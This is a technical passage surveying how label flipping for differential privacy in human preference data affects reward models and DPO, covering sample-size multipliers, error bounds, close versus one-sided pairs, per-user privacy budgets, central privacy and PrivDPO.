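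The logistic curve is almost flat at large gaps. An answer with a lead of 4 wins 98.2% of the clean labels, and one with a lead of 5 wins 99.3%, so it takes many labels to tell the two apart. The proof has to allow for every pair having a gap this large. In a real dataset most pairs are closer. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the average slope is about 0.15, more than eight times the slope at a gap of 4.

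The bound for clean labels contains the same constant, so the constant mostly cancels when a developer compares the two bounds. The theory is therefore useful for estimating how many times more comparisons flipping requires, but not the total number. The lower bound has no such constant, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an upper bound that grows more slowly with the reward range.

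Their simulation shows the expected pattern but doesn't test the multiplier. They drew the true weights and the answers' features from normal distributions, with 3, 5 or 10 features, and generated between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. They trained on clean labels, on flipped labels, and with central privacy, at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In the plotted results, which are for five features, errors fall as the number of comparisons grows, and are largest with flipped labels and smallest with clean ones. They tuned no settings and call the simulations a proof of concept. At ε = 0.1, 10,000 labels are worth only about 25 clean ones by the table above, which is very little for learning five weights.

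### Scores and rankings for many items

Xu and colleagues study a setting without features, in which every item has its own score. There are m items and L users, and each user compares a given pair with probability s, so each item takes part in roughly mLs comparisons. Let v be the average of (1 − 2f)² over the users. With their weighted correction, the largest error in any score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

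√(log(mL)/(mLsv)).

They also prove that no method can get the expected error below a constant times √(1/(mLsv)) for every possible set of scores. This lower bound and the upper bound differ only by a logarithmic factor, so flipping again multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2f)² when everyone uses the same f. That factor stays the same if a normal or Laplace curve replaces the logistic one, although the constants change.

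Xu and colleagues tested this dependence more directly in a simulation. They had 200 simulated users compare every pair of 20 items and varied the privacy budgets across 200 runs. In theory, the errors should grow in proportion to 1/√v, and the correlation between the two was above 0.9 for both the Bradley-Terry model and the version with a normal curve.

Another simulation made privacy stronger as the data grew. Because v is about ε²/4 for small ε, the amount of information stays constant if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mL). The estimates improved with more data when ε shrank somewhat more slowly than that, and got worse when it shrank faster. A platform that attracts four times as many users can therefore halve everyone's ε and keep roughly the same accuracy, but reducing ε much further would make the estimates less accurate.

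Getting the order right usually takes far fewer comparisons than getting the scores right. In the earlier example with 100 clean labels and a 60–40 split, the true reward gap is 0.41 and the standard error of its estimate is 0.20. The estimate could easily be off by half, but its sign is right about 98% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong items in the top K is at most of the order of

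exp(−c·mLsv·g²),

where c is a constant and g is the score difference between the Kth item and the next one. For a full ranking, the share of misordered pairs has a similar bound, averaged over the score differences between all neighboring items, so the closest neighbors cause most of the errors. In one of their simulations, 300 users each compared about half the pairs among 30 items with evenly spaced scores 0.15 apart. The estimated top 15 was right in all 200 runs, with privacy budgets between 1 and 5.

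Keeping the same ranking error still takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons when the error bound is exponential, because the exponent contains the product of v and the number of comparisons. If the developer doesn't collect the extra comparisons, the error can rise sharply. For example, if the bound is 0.0001 with clean labels, at f = 0.25 the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its size and the bound rises to 0.1.

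### The reward of the final language model

Developers care most about how good the trained language model's answers are. For robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that the shortfall in average reward is at most a constant times the error in the model's parameters. The constant depends on the maximum reward and on coverage, meaning how well the starting model's answers vary along every feature that a trained model might use. If coverage is good, the parameter error is proportional to

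[1/(1 − 2f)] · √(d/n),

and so is the shortfall. They conclude that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many samples as ordinary DPO needs with clean data.

This conclusion applies to language models whose log probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to normalization. If the collected pairs don't cover those features well, the bound for this linear case has an extra term that falls only with the fourth root of n. The paper also gives a parameter bound for neural networks, but it includes a term for the network's curvature that doesn't shrink as the data grow and that contains a factor of 1/(1 − 2f) under a square root. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that extra comparisons, however many, will make up for the flips in a real language model.

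Weng and colleagues obtain the same dependence on f and n without assuming a linear model. Their method combines forward correction with a variant of DPO that penalizes large departures from the starting model more heavily. The analysis assumes that the class of candidate models contains the best one under this penalty, and that the implicit reward gaps are bounded. The data need to cover only the answers of the policy that the developer wants to match. The bound still grows exponentially with the maximum reward. Weng and colleagues also prove a similar result for online training, in which raters compare new answers as the model improves. The improved bounds of December 2025 leave the multiplier 1/(1 − 2f)² unchanged, but show that it holds for more kinds of model and for a simpler loss.

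Two months earlier, a different measure of success had produced a faster rate. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, score the language model on its average reward minus the drift penalty, which is the quantity that training maximizes. They fit a reward model with forward correction, lower its rewards where the data are thin, and then compute the best policy for those rewards. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the shortfall is at most

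D²·e^R·log(N)/[β(1 − 2f)²n],

where β is the strength of the drift penalty, R is the maximum reward, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and D² measures how well the starting model covers the best policy's answers. The method assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

The shortfall now shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n because the penalized objective is smooth around its maximum, so small errors in the learned reward lower it very little. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the true reward gap between them is 1, and β = 1. If the learned gap is too large by 0.2, the objective falls 0.0037 short of its maximum. If the gap is too large by 0.1, the shortfall is 0.00095, about a quarter as much. Without the penalty, a developer would always pick the answer with the higher learned reward, and the shortfall would be the whole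 true gap whenever the learned reward ranked the two answers wrongly.

The effective sample size is still (1 − 2f)²n, so flipping labels increases the number of comparisons needed by the same factor as before. Although 1 − 2f is now squared in the error, n is no longer under a square root.

| Error measure | How the error bound depends on f and n | Comparisons needed to halve it, at fixed f |
|---|---|---|
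| Reward gaps and scores | 1/[(1 − 2f)√n] | 4 times as many |
| Ranking | exp(−c(1 − 2f)²n), with c larger for wider gaps | A fixed number more |
| Final model's average reward | 1/[(1 − 2f)√n] | 4 times as many |
| Average reward minus drift penalty | 1/[(1 − 2f)²n] | Twice as many |

In every row, flipped labels match clean ones when there are 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many of them.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is the smaller of a fast rate and a slow one. The fast rate applies only once n exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/[β²(1 − 2f)²], so flips also increase the number of comparisons needed to reach the fast rate. With a weak penalty, that number may be very large.

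The paper's abstract states the fast rate with (e^ε − 1)², where the theorem has (1 − 2f)². The two agree up to a constant factor for ε up to 1, but not for larger ε, where privacy is weaker. At ε = 3, (1 − 2f)² is 0.82, while (e^ε − 1)² is 364, which would make a flipped label worth hundreds of clean ones.

For online training, Wu and colleagues bound the total shortfall over T rounds by a quantity that grows only with the logarithm of T and is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2f)². They note that the algorithm would take too much computation to be practical, so they tested only the version that learns from a fixed dataset.

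That test used a language model with one billion parameters and 38,821 training comparisons from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. The starting model had a win rate of 53.8% on the test set. After training with flipped labels, it was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. For near-even pairs, the training labels at these three levels are equivalent to about 97, 2,300 and 22,500 clean ones, so it isn't surprising that training at ε = 0.1 didn't improve the win rate. Ordinary DPO with clean labels reached 70.4%, but it is a different training method, so the gap between that result and the others doesn't measure how much the flips lowered the win rate.

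## Close, one-sided and rare comparisons

Flipping every label with the same probability f harms some comparisons more than others. When nearly all raters agree, a handful of randomized labels is still enough to show which answer they prefer, but showing how strongly they prefer it can take thousands. When raters are almost evenly split, the flips make it uncertain which answer most of them prefer. If a comparison with a clear preference has only one label and resembles no other comparison, the model learns the preference backwards with probability f, whichever loss it uses.

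### One-sided pairs

A reward model has to learn the reward gap Δ, not just the share p of raters who prefer the first answer. A label's Fisher information about the gap is the squared slope of its win probability, as the gap changes, divided by the label's variance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope and the variance of a clean label are both p(1 − p), so its information is also p(1 − p). Flipping multiplies the slope by 1 − 2f and changes the variance to q(1 − q). The share of the information that survives is therefore

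(1 − 2f)²·p(1 − p)/[q(1 − q)].

For an even split, this is (1 − 2f)², which matches the average effect of flipping. For one-sided pairs, it is much lower. The table uses f = 0.2, and its last two columns give the number of labels needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| Split among raters | True gap | Information that survives | Clean labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
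| 50–50 | 0 | 36% | 16 | 44 |
| 75–25 | 1.10 | 30% | 21 | 72 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 17% | 44 | 264 |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | 2% | 404 | 18,500 |

One-sided pairs lose more information because the few dissenting raters show how large the gap is. Among 100 clean labels on a 99–1 pair, about one is for the worse answer. After flipping, about 20.6 are, compared with 20 if the raters had been unanimous. Chance moves this count by about 4 in either direction, which hides the difference of 0.6. Even at f = 0.01, a 99–1 pair keeps only 49% of its information, while an even pair keeps 96%.

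The direction of a one-sided preference is still easy to learn. At f = 0.2, the majority of seven labels on a 99–1 pair is right 96% of the time.

A developer who only picks the highest-scoring answer can therefore ignore most of this loss. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty is more sensitive to it. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and the penalty strength is 1, a reward gap of 4.6 leaves the worse answer a 1% probability, and a gap of 6.9 leaves it 0.1%. That tenfold difference matters if the worse answer is dangerous. Distinguishing a 99% preference from a 99.9% one by two standard errors takes about 500 clean labels or 22,000 flipped ones.

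This also means that the constant for the reward range in Chowdhury and colleagues' error bounds is not far off for flipped labels, although it looked too pessimistic to be useful. It implies that gaps of 4 require about 200 times as many comparisons as gaps near zero. For a single pair, the actual ratio is 14 with clean labels and 133 at f = 0.2.

### Close pairs

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the first answer. About 270 clean labels give the right majority 95% of the time. If each label is flipped with probability f = 0.25, the first answer wins only 52.5% of the labels, and the same reliability takes about 1,080. For a 51–49 split, it takes about 6,800 clean labels, or about 27,000 with flipping.

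Flipping multiplies the number of labels needed by about four in both cases, so close pairs are affected proportionally less than one-sided ones. But close pairs need so many labels even without flipping that a developer will rarely collect enough. Which kind of pair loses more accuracy depends on how many labels it has. The next table gives the chance that the majority is right at f = 0.25.

| Labels on the pair | 55–45, clean | 55–45, flipped | 90–10, clean | 90–10, flipped |
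|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% | 90% | 70% |
| 11 | 63% | 57% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 101 | 84% | 69% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With one label, flipping lowers the one-sided pair by 20 percentage points and the close pair by 2.5. With 101 labels, the one-sided pair barely drops, while the close pair drops by 15 points.

For a fixed number of comparisons and the same flip probability f for all users, the exponential ranking bounds of Xu and colleagues depend on f and the score difference g between neighboring items only through the product (1 − 2f)g. Flipping a quarter of the labels therefore has the same effect on the bounds as halving every score difference. The top-K bound involves only the gap just below the Kth item, so a developer might reliably identify the best three answers and still be unable to order them.

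Xu and colleagues simulated items with scores evenly spaced 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 apart, and ranking errors fell as the spacing grew. Even at the largest spacing, an item beats its neighbor only 54% of the time. The rankings were good, but the flipping was mild. By the formula above, it had about the same effect as reducing a spacing of 0.15 to 0.13, so the results are weak evidence about how well ranking works under strong privacy.

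Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, which is too few to estimate the win probability of a close pair even without flips. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many labels would estimate a win probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. An even pair needs 97 and a 90–10 pair needs 35, a workload they consider unacceptable. At f = 0.25 the numbers rise to about 384 and 323, so flipping removes most of the advantage that one-sided pairs have with clean labels.

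Lin and colleagues propose discarding close pairs instead. They train a first reward model, use it to estimate every pair's gap, and keep the pairs with large gaps. To check the estimates, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest estimated gaps, and on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest. It agreed with the original human label 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest gaps. The trend matches what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, although repeated verdicts from one model are only a rough substitute for the spread of opinion among people.

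When labels are deliberately flipped, whether this filter helps depends on the goal. It still raises the share of labels that point in the right direction, because after flipping, a label is right at most 1 − f of the time on an obvious pair but only about half the time on an even one. But it discards the labels that are most informative about the size of gaps. At f = 0.2, one label on an even pair carries six times as much information about its gap as one on a 90–10 pair, and about 400 times as much as one on a 99–1 pair.

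### Bias and variance

Standard training systematically shrinks the learned reward gaps, and correcting the loss removes this bias. The correction also increases variance, so the learned gaps differ more from one random set of flips to another. Whether removing the bias is worth the added variance depends on the pair being compared.

With 100 labels on a 90–10 pair at f = 0.2, the true gap is about 2.20, but usual training gives an average of about 1.05 with a standard error of 0.23. Correction raises the average to about 2.20 and the standard error to 0.81. The corrected estimate is more than three times as noisy but usually closer to the truth. On a 55–45 pair, the true gap is 0.20. Usual training gives 0.12 with a standard error of 0.20, and correction gives 0.20 with a standard error of 0.34. The bias here is too small to matter, so the added noise makes the corrected estimate worse.

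In a large-sample approximation, correction reduces the mean squared error of the gap once a 90–10 pair has about 46 labels or a 55–45 pair has about 1,100. The approximation leaves out cases where the corrected gap is infinite and a developer has to cap it.

If all the labels for a pair share one flip probability, correction never changes which option is preferred when the pair is considered alone, because the corrected share of wins is above one half exactly when the observed share is. Correction can repair an order only by putting the gaps within different pairs back on a common scale, as in the example where B overtook A through a chain of comparisons. It does not fix errors caused by having too few labels.

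A test by Xu and colleagues on real choices illustrates this. They used the choices of 60 people among ten cars, covering all 45 pairs, and took the ranking from the clean labels as the truth. They then flipped the labels 200 times, with privacy budgets that differed between users. The average error in the full ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.084 with usual training and 0.076 with their corrected and weighted labels. People had compared all pairs equally often. In that case usual training gets the order right with enough data, so nearly all of the 0.084 is variance. The small improvement presumably comes from the weighting, which makes each label count in proportion to 1 − 2f and so gives noisier labels less influence. Correction alone would have given them more influence than the others.

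### Rare comparisons

Suppose every rater would prefer the first answer, but only a few have compared the pair. With one, three or five labels, the majority is wrong 25%, 16% or 10% of the time at f = 0.25, and 40%, 35% or 32% of the time at f = 0.4.

No correction can repair a single flipped label. Backward and forward correction change how strongly the label affects the rewards, but both still favor the answer marked as preferred. The privacy guarantee makes this unavoidable because it limits how far one report can shift the odds, for a reward model as much as for an adversary. At f = 0.25, the limit is a factor of 3. If similar comparisons already give odds of more than 3 to 1 against the label, the model should favor the other answer. Without such evidence, the model can do no better than follow the label and be wrong a quarter of the time.

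Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why accepting the label of a rare example is usually right. The paper treats a dataset as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as a particular bird species photographed in foliage. Many of them contribute only one example to the training data. Some are so rare that learning their label makes no difference. Others make up roughly one in every n examples, where n is the size of the dataset, so learning their label improves predictions on all later examples of the same kind. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases from one example, so it has to memorize both or lose the useful ones.

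An algorithm that doesn't fit rare examples can lose a lot of accuracy. In Feldman's numerical example, the data contain 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the ith most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. An algorithm that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable.

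Feldman extends the argument to labels that may be wrong. The benefit of memorizing a label is then proportional to the probability that it is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If the preference is clear, nothing else predicts it, and its label is flipped with probability f, this difference is (1 − f) − f, or 1 − 2f. At f = 0.25, memorizing is still worthwhile, but the benefit is half what it would be without flipping, and the model learns a quarter of these comparisons backwards. In a subpopulation with many examples, the model can learn the right answer from the other labels, and memorizing a flipped one can do harm.

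Experiments with image classifiers support the first part of this argument. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), networks memorize some training images that substantially improve their accuracy on similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features. If so, a rare example with a flipped label could do harm beyond its own subpopulation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing wrong patterns may reduce performance when the noise rate is high. None of this work concerns reward models.

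### Correction with only a few labels

Liu (2021) uses Feldman's framework in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* to ask when loss correction helps an individual example. Liu assumes that each example has one true label and that a large network reproduces whatever mix of labels it is trained on.

Suppose three raters all preferred the first answer, each label had a probability f = 0.25 of being flipped, and two of the three were flipped. A network that memorizes the labels gives the first answer a probability of one third, and backward correction lowers this to one sixth. If only one label was flipped, correction raises the probability from two thirds to five sixths. Correction moves the probability further toward whichever answer has more labels, which helps unless most of the labels are wrong, when it makes the error larger.

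Liu proves that correction very probably helps examples that appear often and has a substantial chance of hurting those that appear rarely. At f = 0.25, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of improvement with 24 or more labels. An exact calculation shows that nine labels are enough for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Liu also finds that noisy labels on frequent examples do more total damage when a network memorizes them, but are easier to correct.

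Correction still does best on average with three labels, though. If we cap corrected shares at 0 and 1, as Liu does, and average over all possible flips, correction gives the right answer a probability of 80%, compared with 75% for memorizing and 63% for label smoothing. So the theorem about rare examples describes a risk in individual cases and is not a reason to avoid correction.

Liu recommends label smoothing as the safer choice when an example has few labels. There is a good argument for this when an example has a single label, because smoothing by f = 0.25 makes the network 75% confident in the labelled answer, which is how often that answer is right if raters' preferences are clear. The other methods push the network towards certainty. Smoothing keeps a flipped label from producing an enormous reward gap, though it doesn't change which answer wins. The earlier objection still applies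 to pairs with many labels, where smoothing shrinks gaps that the data could have measured well.

### Borrowing from similar comparisons

A reward model can do better on a rare comparison if that comparison shares features with common ones. The model may learn from thousands of labels on other questions that raters prefer answers that cite a source, and it can apply this to a question that only one person has judged. A flipped label on that question is then only one of many labels that affect the model's prediction.

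For linear rewards, Chowdhury and colleagues measure how well the comparisons support this kind of borrowing. Their coverage parameter κ is the average squared difference between the two answers' features, taken along the combination of features that varies least within pairs. The error bound for the weights in their one-pass method is proportional to

[1/κ] · [1/(1 − 2f)] · √(1/n),

apart from a very slowly growing term and constants for the feature size and reward range. Poor coverage and flipping multiply each other's effects.

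For example, suppose a feature differs between the answers in one of every 1,000 comparisons, and its true weight is 0.5. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons then has 100 that give information about that weight. If the other weights are all known, the estimated sign of this one is wrong about 1% of the time with clean labels, 12% of the time at f = 0.25, and 32% of the time at f = 0.4. For a feature with the same weight that differs in half the comparisons, the estimated sign is almost certain to be right at all three levels.

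The mistake would barely lower overall accuracy, because 999 of every 1,000 pairs don't involve the rare feature. It would also barely raise the error measured in the main theorems of Chowdhury and colleagues, because that measure averages over the collected pairs. If a feature never differs within a pair, κ is zero and no number of labels is enough to estimate the feature's weight, with or without flips.

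### Raters with minority views

Borrowing can also cause errors, because a model may treat raters who disagree with the majority as noise. A single reward model for everyone already favors the majority, and flipping doesn't change which side that is, but it weakens the evidence that a minority exists. If 3% of raters prefer the other answer, 100 clean labels have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At f = 0.2, the dissenters raise the share of labels for the other answer from 20% to 21.8%, and it takes about 2,000 labels for that 1.8-point increase to exceed two standard errors. One-sided gaps are hard to measure for the same reason, since their size depends on how many people dissent.

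A developer who fits a separate model for each group can get a small group's preference backwards. Suppose a group has given 200 labels on some type of choice and prefers the first answer by 60–40. With clean labels, the majority vote favors the wrong answer about 0.2% of the time. At f = 0.25, this rises to 8%. For a group with 10,000 labels, the risk remains negligible.

The weights that Xu and colleagues give to corrected labels could also underrepresent a minority's opinions, because a rater with a privacy budget of 2 gets almost ten times the weight of one with a budget of 0.5. This weighting is efficient in their model, where all raters share the same underlying scores. But if people with unpopular opinions choose stronger privacy, the weighted result will shift towards the majority's opinion. A plain average of the corrected labels is noisier but keeps each group's share of the vote.

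No published work seems to measure how label flipping affects different groups of raters in preference data, and evidence from other fields is mixed. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that differentially private training lowers accuracy more for minorities, including darker-skinned people in facial recognition. Much of that evidence comes from central methods that add noise during training, and the survey notes that the size of the disparity depends on the method. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) studies randomized response, though not for preferences. It calls earlier findings contradictory, since some studies report unequal harm and others slightly fairer results, and notes that most of these studies are purely experimental. Feldman's theory predicts unequal harm, because limits on memorization reduce accuracy most where examples are scarce.

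### Experiments with easy and hard pairs

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) contains the most direct experiment on reward models. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins in one condition and the 30% with the smallest in another. Wu then counted how many of 8,552 test pairs each model ordered differently from a model trained on the original labels.

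For DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter model, reversing the easy pairs changed the order of 23% of the test pairs, and reversing the hard ones changed 40%. Flipping a random 30% of all labels changed 20%. Wu reports that reversing the hard pairs also nearly destroyed the reward signal in a two-billion-parameter model, and concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage.

Wu reversed every label in the chosen group and none in the other pairs, so this doesn't show that random flips do more damage on close pairs. A randomizer with f = 0.3 leaves most labels right in both groups. Reversing a whole group creates a bias that more data would reinforce and that a correction for f = 0.3 would not remove. Wu's experiment is a better model of an attacker, or of raters who share a mistaken habit on difficult questions.

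Reversing the easy pairs also had a surprisingly small effect. In usual training, a label that contradicts a large gap causes the largest updates to the rewards, so one might expect these reversals to do the most harm. Wu doesn't specify which model's margins defined the two groups, which makes the result harder to explain. A cleaner test would flip a random 30% of the labels for the close pairs in one run, and a random 30% for an equally large group of easy pairs in another.

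In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learns where the boundaries between levels lie. The researchers replaced a share of the labels, across all kinds of pairs, with random levels. Three of the seven levels favor the other answer, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of those that expressed a preference. They reported accuracy by category on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models where guessing gives about 50%.

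| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 21% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 43% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

The contrast between the two chat categories fits the theory. When about a third of the preferences are reversed, the model still gets 87% of the ordinary chat pairs right, but its accuracy on the hard pairs is close to chance. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved every label one level up or down, which never reverses a preference, the average score hardly changed.

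Afsharrad and colleagues also describe reasoning as especially sensitive to noise, but the scores don't support this well. Reasoning accuracy falls to 62%, rises to 72%, and is still 67% when the labels contain no information. Since a model trained on pure noise can score 17 points above chance in this category, the category can't reliably show the effect of a few more flips. The hard pairs on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, show no clear trend either. The model gets 42% of them right without noise, which is below chance, and between 35% and 43% at the different noise levels.

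## Choosing the flip probability and where to add the noise

The designer of a flipping scheme has to decide how much privacy to promise, whether the promise covers one label or a whole person, and where to add the noise between the rater and the trained model. These choices can matter more than the choice of loss. If a privacy budget of 3 has to cover all of a person's labels, ten labels from that person together carry less information than one label would. If raters trust the developer with their true labels, the developer can in theory add much less noise, but this advantage can disappear in large networks. PrivDPO, which randomizes training gradients instead of labels, has the same effect on a single training pass as flipping followed by backward correction.

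### One person, many labels

The guarantee described so far covers one label at a time. A designer who wants to protect a person's m labels together has to limit how much the output can reveal when all m of them change at once. Because budgets add up, a total budget of ε leaves ε/m for each label, and the flip probability becomes

f = 1/(1 + e^(ε/m)).

This approaches one half as m grows. The table uses ε = 3 and assumes that raters are almost evenly split, so each noisy label carries as much information as (1 − 2f)² clean ones.

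| Labels per person (m) | Budget per label | Flip probability f | Clean labels that all m are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

At ε = 3, ten labels that share a person's privacy budget carry about a quarter as much information as one label that uses all of it. For a large number of labels m, the total information is close to ε²/(4m), so it falls with each further label. The total is highest when each label has a budget of about 2.2, or one or two labels per person at ε = 3 and about five at ε = 10. A developer who has already collected ten labels from everyone can, at ε = 3, pick one of each person's labels at random, flip it with probability 0.05 and discard the other nine. This gives the same protection as splitting the budget across all ten, and almost four times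 as much information.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, derive the same pattern for linear rewards. With N people and the backward-corrected loss, their error bound grows in proportion to √(m/N)/ε once m is large. Quadrupling the number of labels per person therefore doubles the bound. They also prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can get the error below the order of

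d/√(Nm) + √d/(√m·N·ε),

where d is the number of features. Both terms shrink as m grows, so a better method might be able to benefit from the extra labels.

Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, leaves the labels alone and adds noise during training. It splits the people into groups and trains on one group after another. In each step, it averages each person's gradients, removes outlying averages, and adds just enough noise to hide any one person's contribution. An average over many labels varies less from person to person than a single label does, so the noise can be smaller when people contribute more labels. The guarantee has a second parameter, δ, a small allowance for outputs that break the e^ε limit.

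Zhang and colleagues give the error of their method, AUP-RLHF, as d√d/(√m·N·ε). This can't be the whole error, because with enough people it falls below their own lower bound, and it probably leaves out the ordinary sampling error. In their experiments on sentiment and summarization, AUP-RLHF did better than other methods that protect all of a person's labels, across several model sizes. The method removes outliers, which makes sense only if people mostly agree, and someone with consistently unusual preferences could look like an outlier. The learner also has to see everyone's true labels.

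### Raters with different flip probabilities

When raters choose their own budgets, Xu and colleagues weight each corrected label by (1 − 2f)². For near-even pairs, the information in the labels then adds up, so the effective number of labels is n times the average of (1 − 2f)². With equal weights, the variances add up, and the effective number is n divided by the average of 1/(1 − 2f)². The first number is larger unless everyone has the same f, in which case the two are equal.

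A single rater who chooses a very small ε can ruin an unweighted average. Suppose 99 raters choose ε = 2 and one chooses ε = 0.01. The last rater's label is flipped with probability f = 0.4975, and the correction turns it into about plus or minus 100. With equal weights, all 100 labels together are worth a quarter of one clean label. With Xu and colleagues' weights, they are worth 57 clean labels, because the last rater's label gets almost no weight.

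Forward correction needs no separate weights. If the likelihood uses each label's own flip probability f, the label's influence on the rewards already reflects how informative it is, which depends partly on how the raters split.

Xu and colleagues also ran simulations in which users' budgets varied between 0.2 and 2. Their weighted labels gave better full rankings than counting each item's wins among the flipped labels, a method that weights every label equally.

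Unequal privacy budgets can produce more information than equal ones with the same average. If every rater has ε = 0.5, 100 labels are worth 6 clean ones. If half the raters have ε = 1 and the developer ignores the rest, the same 100 labels are worth almost 11, but the half with ε = 1 get less protection. Below about ε = 1.3, each equal increase in ε adds more information than the last, so spreading a strict budget over everyone is wasteful.

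Letting people choose their own flip probability f reveals information that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. The learner needs each label's f to correct for the flips, and f shows who asked for strong privacy. If people with unpopular opinions tend to ask for more privacy, the request itself reveals something about their opinions.

### Trusting the learner with true labels

Under central privacy, the learner trains on the true labels and only has to ensure that the finished model reveals little about any of them. Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) do this for linear rewards by adding a penalty on large weights and a random term, r·θ, to the ordinary logistic loss. Here θ is the vector of reward weights, and r is a random vector that the learner draws once and keeps secret.

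This hides a label because of an identity used earlier, ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ. Reversing one label changes the total loss by exactly that pair's reward gap, which for linear rewards is a straight-line function of θ. The random term is also a straight-line function of θ. If it is large enough, an observer of the final weights can't tell whether one reversed label or the noise tilted the loss. Each entry of r is normally distributed with standard deviation

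L·√(8 log(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε,

where L is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, this is about 8L.

The learner adds this noise once to a sum over all n comparisons, so its effect on the average shrinks like 1/n. Central privacy therefore adds an error of order 1/(εn), compared with 1/(ε√n) for flipping at small ε. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, ignoring constants and the number of features, the added error is 0.0002 for central privacy and 0.02 for flipping, while the ordinary sampling error is 0.01. With enough data, central privacy adds almost no error, but flipping still multiplies the number of comparisons needed by the same factor.

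Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no central method can improve on this dependence on n and ε. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order d, the number of features, even when features and weights are bounded by constants. The noise term in the upper bound grows with √d. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the noise becomes smaller than the sampling error only after a few tens of comparisons per feature. A reward layer on top of a language model can have several thousand features, so reaching that point may take 100,000 comparisons.

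The proof of privacy also requires the learner to find the exact minimum of the noisy loss, which ordinary training only approaches. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest adding further noise to the final weights to account for the difference. Their simulations used gradient steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

The larger objection to central privacy is that someone has to hold the true labels. Central privacy limits what the published model reveals, but it doesn't protect the labels if a hacker copies the database or a court orders the developer to hand it over. Each new model trained on the true labels also uses up more of the privacy budget, while stored flipped labels can be reused without using more of it.

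For large networks, DP-SGD, the usual central method, may be no more accurate than flipping labels. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every parameter. Jiang and colleagues used it for DPO on a model with three billion parameters and the HH-RLHF dataset, at ε = 16. The implicit rewards ordered 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO. Flipping the labels at ε = 1, a far stronger guarantee, and then training normally gave 60%. Training with DP-SGD also took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

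The comparison is a little unfair to DP-SGD, which protects the prompt and answers as well as the label. But if only the label is secret, most of the noise DP-SGD adds across billions of parameters is unnecessary.

### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO to avoid this waste. In DPO, each example pushes the model's parameters along a direction v, which increases the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The push is proportional to the gradient weight u = σ(−Δ), where Δ is the implicit reward gap in favor of the preferred answer. If the label were reversed, the push along v would be proportional to u − 1. Anyone who knows the texts and the model can compute v, so the label affects only one number, whose two possible values differ by exactly 1.

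PrivDPO randomizes that number. With f = 1/(1 + e^ε) and k = 1/(e^ε − 1), it handles each example in three steps:

1. The model scores the two answers, which gives u.
2. With probability 1 − f, the algorithm replaces u with u + k. Otherwise it uses u − 1 − k, which pushes the model the wrong way.
3. It multiplies the example's DPO loss by the new weight divided by u, treats this factor as a constant, and takes a normal training step.

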